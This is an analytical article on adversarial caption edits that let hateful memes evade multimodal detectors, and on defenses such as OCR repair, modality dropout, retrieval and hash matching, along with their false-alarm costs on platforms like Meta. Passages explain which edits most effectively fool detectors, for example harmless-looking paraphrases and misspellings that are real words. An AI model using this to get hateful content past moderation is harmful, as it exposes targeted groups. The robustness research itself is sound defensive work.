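A guided image attack can push every pixel value in the direction that lowers the score. If the score changes by $g_k$ for each unit of change in value $k$, and no value can move by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift is approximately

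$$\varepsilon \sum_{k=1}^{n} |g_k|$$

With random noise, the pushes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$. If all $n$ values matter equally, guidance makes the attack $\sqrt{n}$ times as strong. This factor is about 388 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, and about 5.5 for a caption with 30 characters. Both figures are rough, because letters don't change by tiny amounts and pixels don't all matter equally. But they fit the 2020 results, in which guidance strengthened image attacks far more than caption attacks.

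In Tong and colleagues' tests, image distortions with intact captions changed MemeCLIP's accuracy by between +0.9 and −2.0 percentage points, while caption edits with intact images lowered it by up to 3.5. MemeBLIP2 lost up to 1.9 points from image distortions and up to 4.9 from caption edits. No image distortion lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy, and the worst caption edit lowered it by 1.8 points. The comparison is uneven because HotFlip, one of the caption edits, chooses characters for each caption, while none of the image distortions was tailored to an individual meme.

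The attacks also differed in which of the detectors' inputs they affected. In 2020, the extracted text stayed intact when the image changed, and the image encoders couldn't read much of the caption. In the 2023 HateProof tests, image distortions could also damage the extracted text, which may have made the image attacks look stronger. In *Rainbow Noise*, each change affected only one of the detector's inputs.

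The findings are compatible. How much a change harms detection depends on its size as well as on the detector's sensitivity to it, so neither result shows which input the detector uses more.

### A test that would separate the routes

The four-version comparison that would have separated the routes in the HateProof tests also works for edited captions:

| | Original words in the image | Edited words in the image |
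|---|---|---|
| **Original extracted text** | $s_{00}$ | $s_{01}$ |
| **Edited extracted text** | $s_{10}$ | $s_{11}$ |

The scores are again in log-odds. The drop from $s_{00}$ to $s_{10}$ is the effect through the text encoder, and the drop from $s_{00}$ to $s_{01}$ is the effect through the image encoder. If the two effects simply add up, the version with both edits should score $s_{10} + s_{01} - s_{00}$. The difference from that prediction is

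$$J = s_{11} - s_{10} - s_{01} + s_{00}$$

Suppose the original meme scores 2.0, editing only the extracted text gives 1.6, and editing only the image gives 1.7. If the two effects simply added, making both edits would give 1.3, which is still hateful at a threshold of zero. If the actual score is −0.5, then $J = -1.8$ and the detector misses the meme, which it would have caught if either copy of the caption had been left unedited.

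For an edit to a decisive word, the explanations predict:

| Explanation | Only the extracted text edited | Only the image edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on keywords in the extracted text | Large drop | Almost no drop | Same drop as from the text alone |
| Adding without relating | Some drop, the same for every picture | Some drop | Sum of the two drops |
| Blurred embeddings | Small drop, similar for an unimportant word | Small drop, similar for an unimportant word | Small drop |

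Telling the explanations apart requires two comparisons beyond the four versions. Repeating the test with the picture from the benign image confounder would show whether the effect of editing the extracted text depends on the picture, in which case the detector isn't just adding the contributions of text and picture. Editing an unimportant word of similar length would test for blurring, because a detector that relies on keywords should react much less to that edit.

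A large negative $J$ wouldn't fit the simple form of any of the three explanations. It would show that the detector uses one copy of the caption to make up for damage to the other, so string-only tests such as *Rainbow Noise* would miss most of the damage.

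## What makes a detector harder to evade, and at what cost?

Developers can defend against caption edits at every stage, from OCR to the final classification. Most published tests of these defenses used missing text, image noise or unfamiliar topics. Few used captions redrawn to fool the detector, and hardly any included an attacker who knew about the defense.

### Repairing the extracted text

Better OCR mainly helps detectors that depend on typed text. In tests by Breiteneder and colleagues, OCR errors lowered MOMENTA's F1 by 11.3 points, so better OCR could restore roughly that much at most. It helps vision-language models less, because they can recognize many of the printed words themselves. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025), adding OCR text raised most models' accuracy by about 0.7 to 2.35 percentage points, but GPT-4o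 did better without it. None of these memes had captions edited to evade detection.

Software can also repair the extracted string before it reaches the tokenizer. A normalizer can replace a Cyrillic "о" in "hello" with a Latin one, and a spelling corrector can change "lvoe" back to "love". CLIP's text encoder then gets the tokens it learned in training. Neither step helps against paraphrases or coded wording. An attacker who knew about the corrector could choose a misspelling that is a real word, such as "hat" for "hate". A corrector that changes only unknown words would miss it, and one that guesses from context might change "hat" to "hate" in a harmless joke, making it look hateful.

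A more cautious design would score the meme with both the original and the corrected text and keep the higher score, but this can only increase the number of memes flagged. If each version alone falsely flags 2% of benign memes, using both falsely flags 2% to 4%, depending on how often they flag the same memes. There seems to be no published test of a spelling corrector in front of a CLIP-based meme detector.

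### Training on redrawn captions

Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025), in *Labels or Input?*, come closest to training detectors on captions edited in the image itself. They selected memes from the Hateful Memes dataset that were hateful only because of the caption. One model described each background, GPT-4o-mini wrote a neutral caption to suit it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew a new meme with a similar background and the new words. The team then trained detectors with and without the 2,479 new memes and tested them on the original ones:

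| Model | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, caption only | 59.1% → 58.2% | 55.5 → 58.0 |
| CLIP | 58.3% → 58.6% | 47.7 → 51.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.8% → 71.9% | 69.6 → 71.3 |

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size. About 59% of the test memes are benign, so with or without the new memes, CLIP was no more accurate than a detector that labels every meme benign. Its higher F1 probably means that it flagged more memes, and that almost as many of the additional flags were wrong as right.

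The new memes are text confounders, because the new wording removes the hate. To resist evasion, a detector also needs examples in which the wording changes but the label stays the same. Developers could make these by drawing a disguised caption into a hateful meme, running OCR on the result and keeping the hateful label. They would need to disguise benign captions too, or the detector might learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate.

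Ordinary drawing software would be safer than an image generator for adding captions to memes. When Singh and colleagues checked 200 of their new memes, seven had no caption.

Such training can also make a detector worse. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained UNITER on altered copies of memes, its scores on edited MAMI memes fell. Tong and colleagues added a Text Denoising Adapter to MemeBLIP2, which lowered its accuracy on unedited memes.

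### One network for both inputs

Instead of repairing the text, developers can train a detector to manage without it. Breiteneder and colleagues do this by putting CLIP's image and text embeddings through the same small network. The network has two blocks, each with a fully connected layer, batch normalization, a ReLU and dropout, which switches off some units at random during training. It processes the image embedding $x_v$ and the text embedding $x_t$ separately and produces one score per class for each. The detector adds these scores and converts the sums to probabilities:

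$$p = \text{softmax}\left(h(x_v) + h(x_t)\right)$$

Here $h$ is the shared network. If a meme has no extracted text, the detector uses $h(x_v)$ alone.

The team tested the method on HarMeme's COVID-19 memes, removing the extracted text from some of the test memes but leaving the images unchanged. These are the F1 scores for separating harmful memes from harmless ones:

| Detector | All memes have text | 70% have text | 50% have text | 10% have text |
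|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENTA | 80.8 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 43.0 |
| MMBT | 78.0 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 57.0 |
| CLIP embeddings fused before the network | 80.8 | 66.8 | 56.3 | 17.3 |
| CLIP embeddings through the shared network | 78.7 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 61.0 |

The shared network scores 2.1 points lower than a detector that fuses the embeddings first when every meme has text, but 43.7 points higher when only a tenth of them do. Its advantage over MMBT, an older detector, is negligible until most of the text is missing.

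The design has a weakness that may not show up on HarMeme. With two classes, the log-odds of "harmful" are the sum of the image's contribution and the caption's. This is additive fusion, which can't separate the four tumbleweed and crowd memes. The weakness could matter more on the Hateful Memes dataset, where multiplying image and text features helped much more than on COVID-19 memes.

### UniSafe

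Antar, Ador and colleagues (2026), in *UniSafe*, use a similar idea but give each input its own small network. CLIP's frozen encoders produce 512 numbers for the image and 512 for the text. Two separate networks, each with two layers, convert them into vectors $z_v$ and $z_t$ of 256 numbers. UniSafe averages whichever vectors are available and passes the result to a single linear classifier. With both inputs, the score is

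$$s = w \cdot \frac{z_v + z_t}{2} + b$$

During training, UniSafe drops the caption and the image each with a probability of 30%, and draws again if both would be dropped. This technique, called modality dropout, trains the classifier on some captions without images and some images without captions. An optional loss term, $0.1\,\lVert z_v - z_t\rVert^2$, pulls each meme's image and text vectors closer together.

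These are the average AUROCs over three training runs on the 500 development memes of the Hateful Memes dataset:

| System | Both inputs | Image only | Caption only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSafe | 68.65 | 65.09 | 64.89 |
| UniSafe without modality dropout | 68.92 | 64.24 | 64.79 |
| UniSafe without the extra loss | 68.69 | 65.11 | 64.89 |
| Separate classifiers for each situation | 68.53 | 65.18 | 64.55 |

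UniSafe does about as well as three separate classifiers, so it is a simpler way to handle images that fail to load or text extraction that fails. The evidence that it is more robust is weak. Antar and colleagues call modality dropout the main source of robustness, but it adds only 0.85 points when the caption is missing and 0.10 when the image is missing. An AUROC measured on 500 memes has a standard error of more than two points, although comparing systems on the same memes reduces the uncertainty. The scores are also all low. Radford and colleagues got 77.3 on the development set from CLIP's image features alone, probably with a larger version of CLIP.

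UniSafe averages separate scores for the image and the caption, so it has the same limit as the shared network. Antar and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may do worse when a conflict between text and image is decisive, as it often is in memes.

### Why a misleading caption is harder than a missing one

A detector can ignore a missing caption, but it counts a caption edited to look harmless as evidence that the meme is benign. Suppose a detector adds the log-odds contributions from the image and caption, and flags a meme when the total is positive. A hateful meme gets 0.8 from its image and 1.2 from its caption. Without the caption, the total is 0.8 and the detector still flags the meme. If an edited caption contributes −1.0, the total is −0.2 and the detector misses it.

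Breiteneder and colleagues also tested detectors with PaddleOCR's text, which contains errors but isn't deliberately misleading. The F1 scores for sorting COVID-19 memes into three levels of harm were:

| Extracted text | MOMENTA | Shared network |
|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| From PaddleOCR | 40.8 | 50.0 |
| None | 16.6 | 51.1 |

The shared network did slightly better with no text than with the text PaddleOCR extracted. The difference is too small to mean much on a test set of a few hundred memes, but the faulty text evidently didn't help. Neither this study nor UniSafe used edited captions, and their images always contained the original words, which an edit rendered into the image would also change.

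### Giving less weight to an uncertain input

A detector could also reduce the influence of a caption it can't classify with confidence. Fatimi, Sabbar and Bekkhoucha (2026), in *Adaptive Evidential Fusion for Hateful Meme Classification Utilizing the Dempster–Shafer Theory*, train BERT on the captions and a classifier on CLIP's image features, then combine their verdicts. If a classifier gives a probability $p$ that the meme is hateful and has a reliability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it assigns these amounts of belief:

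$$m(\text{hateful}) = \alpha p, \qquad m(\text{benign}) = \alpha(1-p), \qquad m(\text{undecided}) = 1-\alpha$$

Dempster's rule combines the outputs of two classifiers, each of which divides its belief among "hateful", "benign" and "undecided". The rule multiplies each share from one classifier by each share from the other. A product counts towards "hateful" if both shares are "hateful", or if one is "hateful" and the other is "undecided". The rule discards the products of a "hateful" share and a "benign" share. Their total is the conflict, $K$, and the rule divides the remaining products by $1-K$.

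One version calculates the reliability of each verdict from its entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$\alpha = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy weighting works well if an edit leaves the text classifier unsure. At $p = 0.5$, the text classifier's reliability is zero, so the result depends only on the image. But if the edited caption looks harmless, the text classifier may give a confident $p = 0.1$, which has a reliability of 0.53. An image classifier that correctly gives $p = 0.7$ gets only 0.12. The combined belief is then 0.09 for "hateful" and 0.47 for "benign", so the detector misses the meme. Fatimi and colleagues note that entropy weighting can favor confident mistakes. An attacker who knew this would look for harmless-looking wording instead of garbling the caption.

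They compared three ways of setting the reliabilities on unedited memes from the Hateful Memes dataset:

| Reliability | Accuracy | AUROC | Average conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for each classifier | 70.4% | 68.7 | 0.12 |
| From entropy | 70.4% | 69.6 | 0.25 |
| From a small trained network | 70.2% | 70.8 | 0.11 |

Adjusting the weights for each meme made no real difference to accuracy. Fatimi and colleagues report only 63.2% for simple averaging, but Dempster's rule can't explain the gap. If both classifiers have the same reliability, the difference between the combined beliefs is

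$$m(\text{hateful}) - m(\text{benign}) = \frac{\alpha(2-\alpha)}{1-K}\,(p_T + p_I - 1)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_I$ are the text and image probabilities. This is positive exactly when their average is above 0.5, so the verdict is the same as with averaging. The fixed reliabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, so nearly every verdict should have been the same. The gain probably comes from other differences between the systems.

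MemePIVOT's uncertainty weighting is also untested against evasive edits.

### Keeping and comparing both copies of the caption

When Liu and colleagues stopped CLIP from reading misleading words in photographs, it identified the objects much better. But in a meme, the words are part of the message. A detector that removes them depends entirely on OCR for the caption, and if OCR fails, the detector has only the background picture. Kumar and Nandakumar found no benefit from removing the words, even when the detector was given accurate typed captions.

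A detector could also check the extracted text against the words printed in the image, either by measuring how well CLIP's image embedding matches a sentence quoting that text or by having a vision-language model transcribe the caption and comparing the two versions. A large mismatch might reveal that pale letters or a decorative font had kept the OCR software from reading the caption correctly. It wouldn't reveal a paraphrase or a code word, because the image and the extracted text would contain the same harmless-looking words. The check would have to compare the text with the printed words, not the scene, because ordinary memes often pair a picture with words that don't describe it.

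No published study seems to have tested whether such a disagreement can reveal an edited caption. False warnings could be common, because PaddleOCR's output had a word error rate of 0.52 against the dataset's text even on ordinary memes. The conflict $K$ that Fatimi and colleagues measure compares two verdicts, not two copies of the caption. It can also be small when the verdicts are opposite. In the example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, it is only 0.04 because the image classifier has so little weight.

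### Searching a store of known memes

Moderators can respond to a new disguise without retraining the detector by adding examples to a store of labeled memes, like the one that Mei and colleagues built for RGCL. A new meme's nearest neighbors in the store vote on it, and the probability that it is hateful is

$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k s_k\right)$$

In this formula, $K$ is the number of neighbors, $s_k$ is the cosine similarity of neighbor $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if that neighbor is hateful and −1 if it is benign. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability, which is above 0.5 when the total is positive.

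Adding one example of a new disguise to the store may not be enough to catch it. If a disguised meme matches a stored copy with a similarity of 0.98 but its other three neighbors are benign memes at 0.5, the total is $0.98 - 1.5 = -0.52$ and the detector lets it through. With three stored copies and one benign neighbor, the total is $2.94 - 0.5 = 2.44$ and the detector flags it. The first copies of a new disguise will therefore usually get through, and an attacker who knows about the store can keep changing the caption.

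Mei and colleagues tested retrieval on unfamiliar topics. They trained detectors on HarMeme's COVID-19 memes and tested them on the Hateful Memes dataset, with these AUROCs:

| Detector | Ordinary trained classifier | Vote with a store of COVID-19 memes | Vote with a store of Hateful Memes examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-CLIPper | 52.4 | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| RGCL | 59.4 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B with retrieval-based training | 59.5 | not given | 77.1 |

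The new store helped only the detectors with retrieval-based training. Mei and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy improved with more neighbors, up to about 20. When the training and test memes came from the same dataset, voting was no better than the trained classifier (90.8 against 91.1).

These tests changed the topic of the memes but didn't disguise their captions. A later version of the work, *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports that its method withstands adversarial attacks better than ordinary fine-tuning, though the abstract doesn't specify the attacks.

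*Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents PATMD, which retrieves advice instead of votes. GPT-4o explains how a model might misjudge each stored meme, for example by taking irony literally. PATMD then finds the stored memes most like the new one in content and in how they express harm, and adds their explanations to a vision-language model's prompt.

On hateful memes, this raised the accuracy of InternVL3-14B from 68.25% to 76.95%. Choosing the candidate memes at random still gave 73.07%, so more than half of the gain came from general advice rather than from finding relevant examples. On 500 recent political memes, with no new examples in the store, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.6%. The retrieval adds about 0.7 seconds per meme.

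The robustness test scattered random black and white pixels over the images. PATMD lost more accuracy than InternVL3-14B alone (1.41 percentage points versus 0.50) but remained more accurate (75.54% versus 67.75%). The test doesn't show how PATMD would handle a misspelling or a paraphrase, let alone an edit chosen to retrieve the wrong advice.

### What extra sensitivity costs

A defense that makes a detector more sensitive to disguised captions will often flag more benign memes too. This matters much more on a platform than on a benchmark, because hateful memes are a far smaller share of what people post. If a share $\pi$ of all memes is hateful, and the detector flags a share $r$ of hateful memes and $f$ of benign ones, the share of flagged memes that really are hateful is

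$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that people post a million memes a day, 0.5% of them are hateful, and a fifth of the hateful ones have disguised captions. The detector catches 70% of the undisguised hateful memes and 40% of the disguised ones. A defense raises the 40% to 65%, but also raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%.

| | Without the defense | With the defense |
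|---|---|---|
| Undisguised hateful memes caught (of 4,000) | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Disguised hateful memes caught (of 1,000) | 400 | 650 |
| Benign memes flagged (of 995,000) | 19,900 | 29,850 |
| Precision | 13.9% | 10.4% |

The defense catches 250 more hateful memes and causes 9,950 more false alarms, or about 40 for each extra catch. If a moderator needs 20 seconds per flagged meme, the extra flags add about 57 hours of review a day.

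The same defense would raise accuracy from 81% to 83% on a benchmark with 500 hateful and 500 benign memes, if a fifth of the hateful ones were disguised. It would catch 25 more hateful memes and cause only five more false alarms. On the platform, however, accuracy would fall from 97.8% to 96.9%.

The result depends heavily on how common hateful memes are. If they made up 5% of posts instead of 0.5%, the detector would raise about four more false alarms for each additional hateful meme it caught. The assumed false-alarm rates are also optimistic. Even after steering vectors greatly reduced its false alarms, the Qwen3-VL model tuned on Hateful Memes flagged 38% of the benign memes in FBHM, a deliberately difficult benchmark. At that rate, the detector in this example would flag about 378,000 benign memes a day.

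## How much of this applies to moderation on real platforms?

Real platforms leave some hateful memes up and take some harmless ones down, but the public record doesn't show how often edited captions cause these errors. Facebook and Instagram are unusually well documented. Their owner, Meta, publishes general descriptions of its systems, and the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, questions the company and publishes many of the answers. Facebook created the Hateful Memes dataset, but that doesn't mean Meta uses any of the detectors researchers have tested on it.

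### What happens to a meme on Facebook or Instagram

According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. An edited caption can therefore change which of these actions the platform takes. Suppose a platform deletes memes that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a reviewer. An edit that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.7 prevents automatic deletion, but the reviewer can still read the words and remove the meme. An edit that lowers the score to 0.5 avoids both deletion and review. Tests with a single threshold can't distinguish these outcomes.

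Users can also report a meme that the system missed, and Meta uses both technology and reviewers to handle reports. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company's technology finds more than 90% of violating content before anyone reports it, for most types of violation. This percentage covers only the content Meta acts on, so it leaves out disguised memes that the technology misses and nobody reports. If people posted 1,000 hateful memes, and Meta's technology found 450 and users reported another 50, the figure would be 90% even though the other 500 memes stayed up.

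Meta is now changing these systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, Meta said in January 2025 that it had started using large language models for second opinions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement", with people still making the most complex decisions. Meta says the new systems are better at understanding code words and emoji meanings, which should help with some disguised captions. However, it gives results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation but not for hate speech, and it doesn't name the models.

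### Matching against banks of known images

Platforms also compare new images with ones they have already judged. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from a professional association for moderation staff, explains that a platform may automatically remove a very similar image or send it to a reviewer.

Meta calls its collections of images Media Matching Service banks. When reviewers add an image to a bank, software converts it into a hash, a short string of data that identifies it. Each bank covers a particular policy, such as hate speech, or part of one. Meta told the Oversight Board in the *Colombian police cartoon* case (2022) that it can set a bank to delete matching images, put a warning over them or leave them alone, and that it can scan old posts as well as new ones.

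Matching depends on how different two hashes can be and still count as the same image. PDQHash, a widely used method, turns an image into 256 ones and zeros. The distance between two hashes $a$ and $b$ is the number of positions where they differ:

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{256} |a_i - b_i|$$

A missing letter changes few pixels, so even a strict limit on this distance may catch the misspelled copy. Redrawing the caption in larger letters or in a different place changes more of the image, so a strict limit may miss the copy. A looser limit would catch more of these copies, but also harmless memes built on the same picture. Even a strict limit may match a hateful meme to a copy that one changed word has made harmless, because the hash doesn't represent what the words mean.

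Paudel, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *PIXELMOD*, measured this trade-off on images from Twitter, mostly about the 2020 US election. They counted a match as correct if both the picture and its words were similar. The table gives each method's precision and recall:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PDQHash, distance up to 32 | 99.2% | 79.8% |
| PDQHash, distance up to 40 | 97.5% | 83.8% |
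| CLIP embeddings of the image and its OCR text | 88.3% | 82.8% |
| PDQHash, distance up to 90, with a check of the OCR text | 99.0% | 97.9% |

The last method, PIXELMOD, combines a very loose image match with a comparison of the words. The recall figures are probably too high for heavily edited memes, because the team built its answer key from images that the hashes had retrieved at their loosest settings. A copy too different for either hash to find didn't count as a miss.

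### Checking the words as well as the picture

PIXELMOD's text check compares short runs of characters. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of four-character runs in two captions, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

PIXELMOD accepts a match if the overlap is at least 0.05. Counting spaces as characters, the captions from the skunk and tumbleweed memes give these results:

| Original caption | New caption | Still cruel over the same picture? | Overlap |
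|---|---|---|---|
| love the way you smell today | love the way you smel today | Yes | 0.81 |
| love the way you smell today | you smell lovely today | Yes | 0.33 |
| look how many people love you | look how many people hate you | No | 0.63 |
| love the way you smell today | skunks have a very particular smell | No | 0.06 |

All four pairs pass, so a bank that used this setting to delete hateful memes would also delete the two harmless ones if their pictures matched. Raising the limit wouldn't fix this, because the harmless tumbleweed caption overlaps more with its original than the cruel paraphrase does. The setting worked well on election images because Paudel and colleagues wanted to find images with similar words, not to distinguish a hateful meme from its benign confounder.

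Meta has known about this problem since at least 2020. Its *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) shows an image that looks nearly identical to a piece of misinformation but has a harmless banner, and explains that the two shouldn't match. Later that year, *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) introduced SimSearchNet++, an image-matching model that uses OCR to verify matches between images with text. Meta was also working on recognizing the same claim in different words, such as "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe".

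Both posts are about misinformation, and they don't show how strictly Meta's hate speech banks compare words. In a comment on the Colombian case, the digital rights group CDT (2022) complained that Meta publishes little information about its banks.

### Oversight Board cases

In the Colombian case, a mistake in a bank led to a post's removal. In September 2020, a Facebook user posted a cartoon based on the crest of Colombia's national police, with officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organizations, although Meta says two reviewers must agree before an image enters this type of bank. In January 2022, Meta's system matched the 16-month-old post to the bank and removed it.

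The bank also removed other people's copies. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, who still hadn't fixed the problem a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then restored the posts. It refused to let the Board publish the total number of removals, so the public can't tell how many people lost a post and never appealed.

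These were copies of the same cartoon, not edited versions. A looser match would have spread the mistake to altered versions too.

In its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said that more teams would adopt a "circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals. Meta also moves harmless images into "ignore" banks to protect them from removal. If the matching were too loose, someone could put a hateful caption on a protected picture and the new meme might be protected too. Meta declined to publish its banks' error rates broken down by content policy, arguing that they would be misleading because a later step can correct an earlier mistake.

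The Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* decision concerns a widely reused cartoon of a sweating character trying to choose between two buttons. In December 2020, a Facebook user replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag and labeled one button with a claim denying the Armenian genocide and the other with a claim justifying it. One moderator judged that the meme broke the rules on hate speech, another the rules on cruel content, and Facebook removed it. A majority of the Board restored it because the format usually highlights a contradiction and the user was criticizing the Turkish government. A minority thought the user's intention was unclear.

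People, not an image bank, made that mistake, but the meme would be hard for either to classify. A text classifier would detect a hateful sentence, and image matching might link the cartoon to thousands of unrelated jokes.

The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which a hateful meme stayed up. An Instagram user posted a meme of Squidward, a children's cartoon character, with a speech bubble full of false claims about the Holocaust. Users reported it six times. Automated systems handled four of the reports and either found no violation or closed the report under rules introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic. Human reviewers handled the other two and left the meme up. Meta removed it only after the Board took the case.

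The claims were in plain English, so disguised words can't explain why the reviewers left the meme up. When the Board asked how well Meta removes Holocaust denial, the company had no data, partly because reviewers label such posts only as "hate speech". Without more detailed labels, Meta would also struggle to measure how often disguised captions get through.

Sometimes reviewers understand the words but disagree about the rule, and better OCR or fusion wouldn't settle that disagreement. In 2024, Meta's reviewers left up two images with text attacking immigrants, one in Germany and one in Poland. The Polish post had more than 150,000 views and 15 reports for hate speech, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board seeks public comments on hate speech moderation* (2024). Meta's policy experts reviewed both images again and still found them acceptable. In the Oversight Board's *Criticism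 of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority decided both broke the rules and should come down.

Platforms also change their rules. Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, after the Hateful Memes dataset came out, and revised its hate speech policy again in January 2025. A detector trained on the 2020 labels may therefore misclassify memes under the current rules even if it reads every caption correctly.

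The Board chooses its cases, so they show how errors happen but not how common each type is.

### Memes in the wild

*Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) tested whether detectors trained on the Hateful Memes dataset also worked on 2,840 memes from Pinterest. About 77% were traditional memes, 15% were only text, and 7% were screenshots, such as pictures of conversations.

The team compared detectors on Hateful Memes with typed captions, the same memes with text from OCR, and a sample of the Pinterest memes with text from OCR. In all three tests, 37% of the memes were labeled hateful. These are the F1 scores for detecting hate:

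| Detector | Hateful Memes, typed captions | Hateful Memes, OCR text | Pinterest, OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on CLIP's image features | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |
| Late Fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| BERT, caption only | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| MMBT Grid | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Concat BERT | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |

Typed captions clearly raise the caption-only detector's score, which fell by 0.088 when the detector received OCR text instead and did not fall further on the Pinterest memes. Late Fusion's score fell by only 0.028 with OCR text but by another 0.094 on Pinterest, so most of its drop came from the change of memes or labels. Kirk and colleagues write that all three text-and-image detectors did worst on Pinterest, but MMBT Grid did slightly better there than on Hateful Memes with OCR text.

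The CLIP classifier received no extracted text, so OCR errors couldn't affect it. It scored only slightly higher than the 0.54 a detector would get by flagging every meme, although Kirk and colleagues say it generalizes very well. The labels were also unreliable, because the team counted a meme as hateful if it came up in a search for phrases like "offensive memes" and as harmless if it came up in a search for words like "cute" or "wholesome".

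The clean layouts of the Hateful Memes dataset also make detection easier. OCR software may extract names, times and button labels from a screenshot of a conversation along with the message. CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, so part of a long conversation won't fit. Tests that edit a typed caption also leave out OCR errors, and text extracted on a platform may contain several of these in addition to the edit.

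### Do people edit captions to avoid removal?

People disguise words and images to get past moderation, though there is little direct evidence about the captions of hateful memes. For the Holocaust denial case, the Board commissioned a study of public Facebook and Instagram posts, which found that some users replace vowels with symbols or use memes and cartoons to imply what they don't want to write openly. It is unclear from the decision whether the symbols appeared in images or in ordinary text. The difference matters because only words in images have to go through OCR.

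In 2020, Meta found that people selling face masks and other banned products were changing the pictures in their ads to avoid its screening. Meta's *The image similarity challenge and data set for detecting image manipulation* lists overlaid text and emojis among the changes the company sees on its platforms. But people also add text to pictures to make jokes, so the list doesn't show how often they do it to avoid removal.

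*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,002 real Chinese text posts that had escaped moderation until users reported them. These posts show that disguised wording can get past moderation in practice, but not how well it works in memes.

Collections of reported posts leave out those whose disguises nobody noticed. To estimate how many hateful memes get through because of edited captions, a platform would need to randomly sample all memes, including those its systems had removed, and have people who know the current codes label them. The sample would have to be large. If 0.5% of memes were hateful and a fifth of those had disguised captions, as in the earlier invented example, 100,000 memes would contain only about 100 disguised ones.
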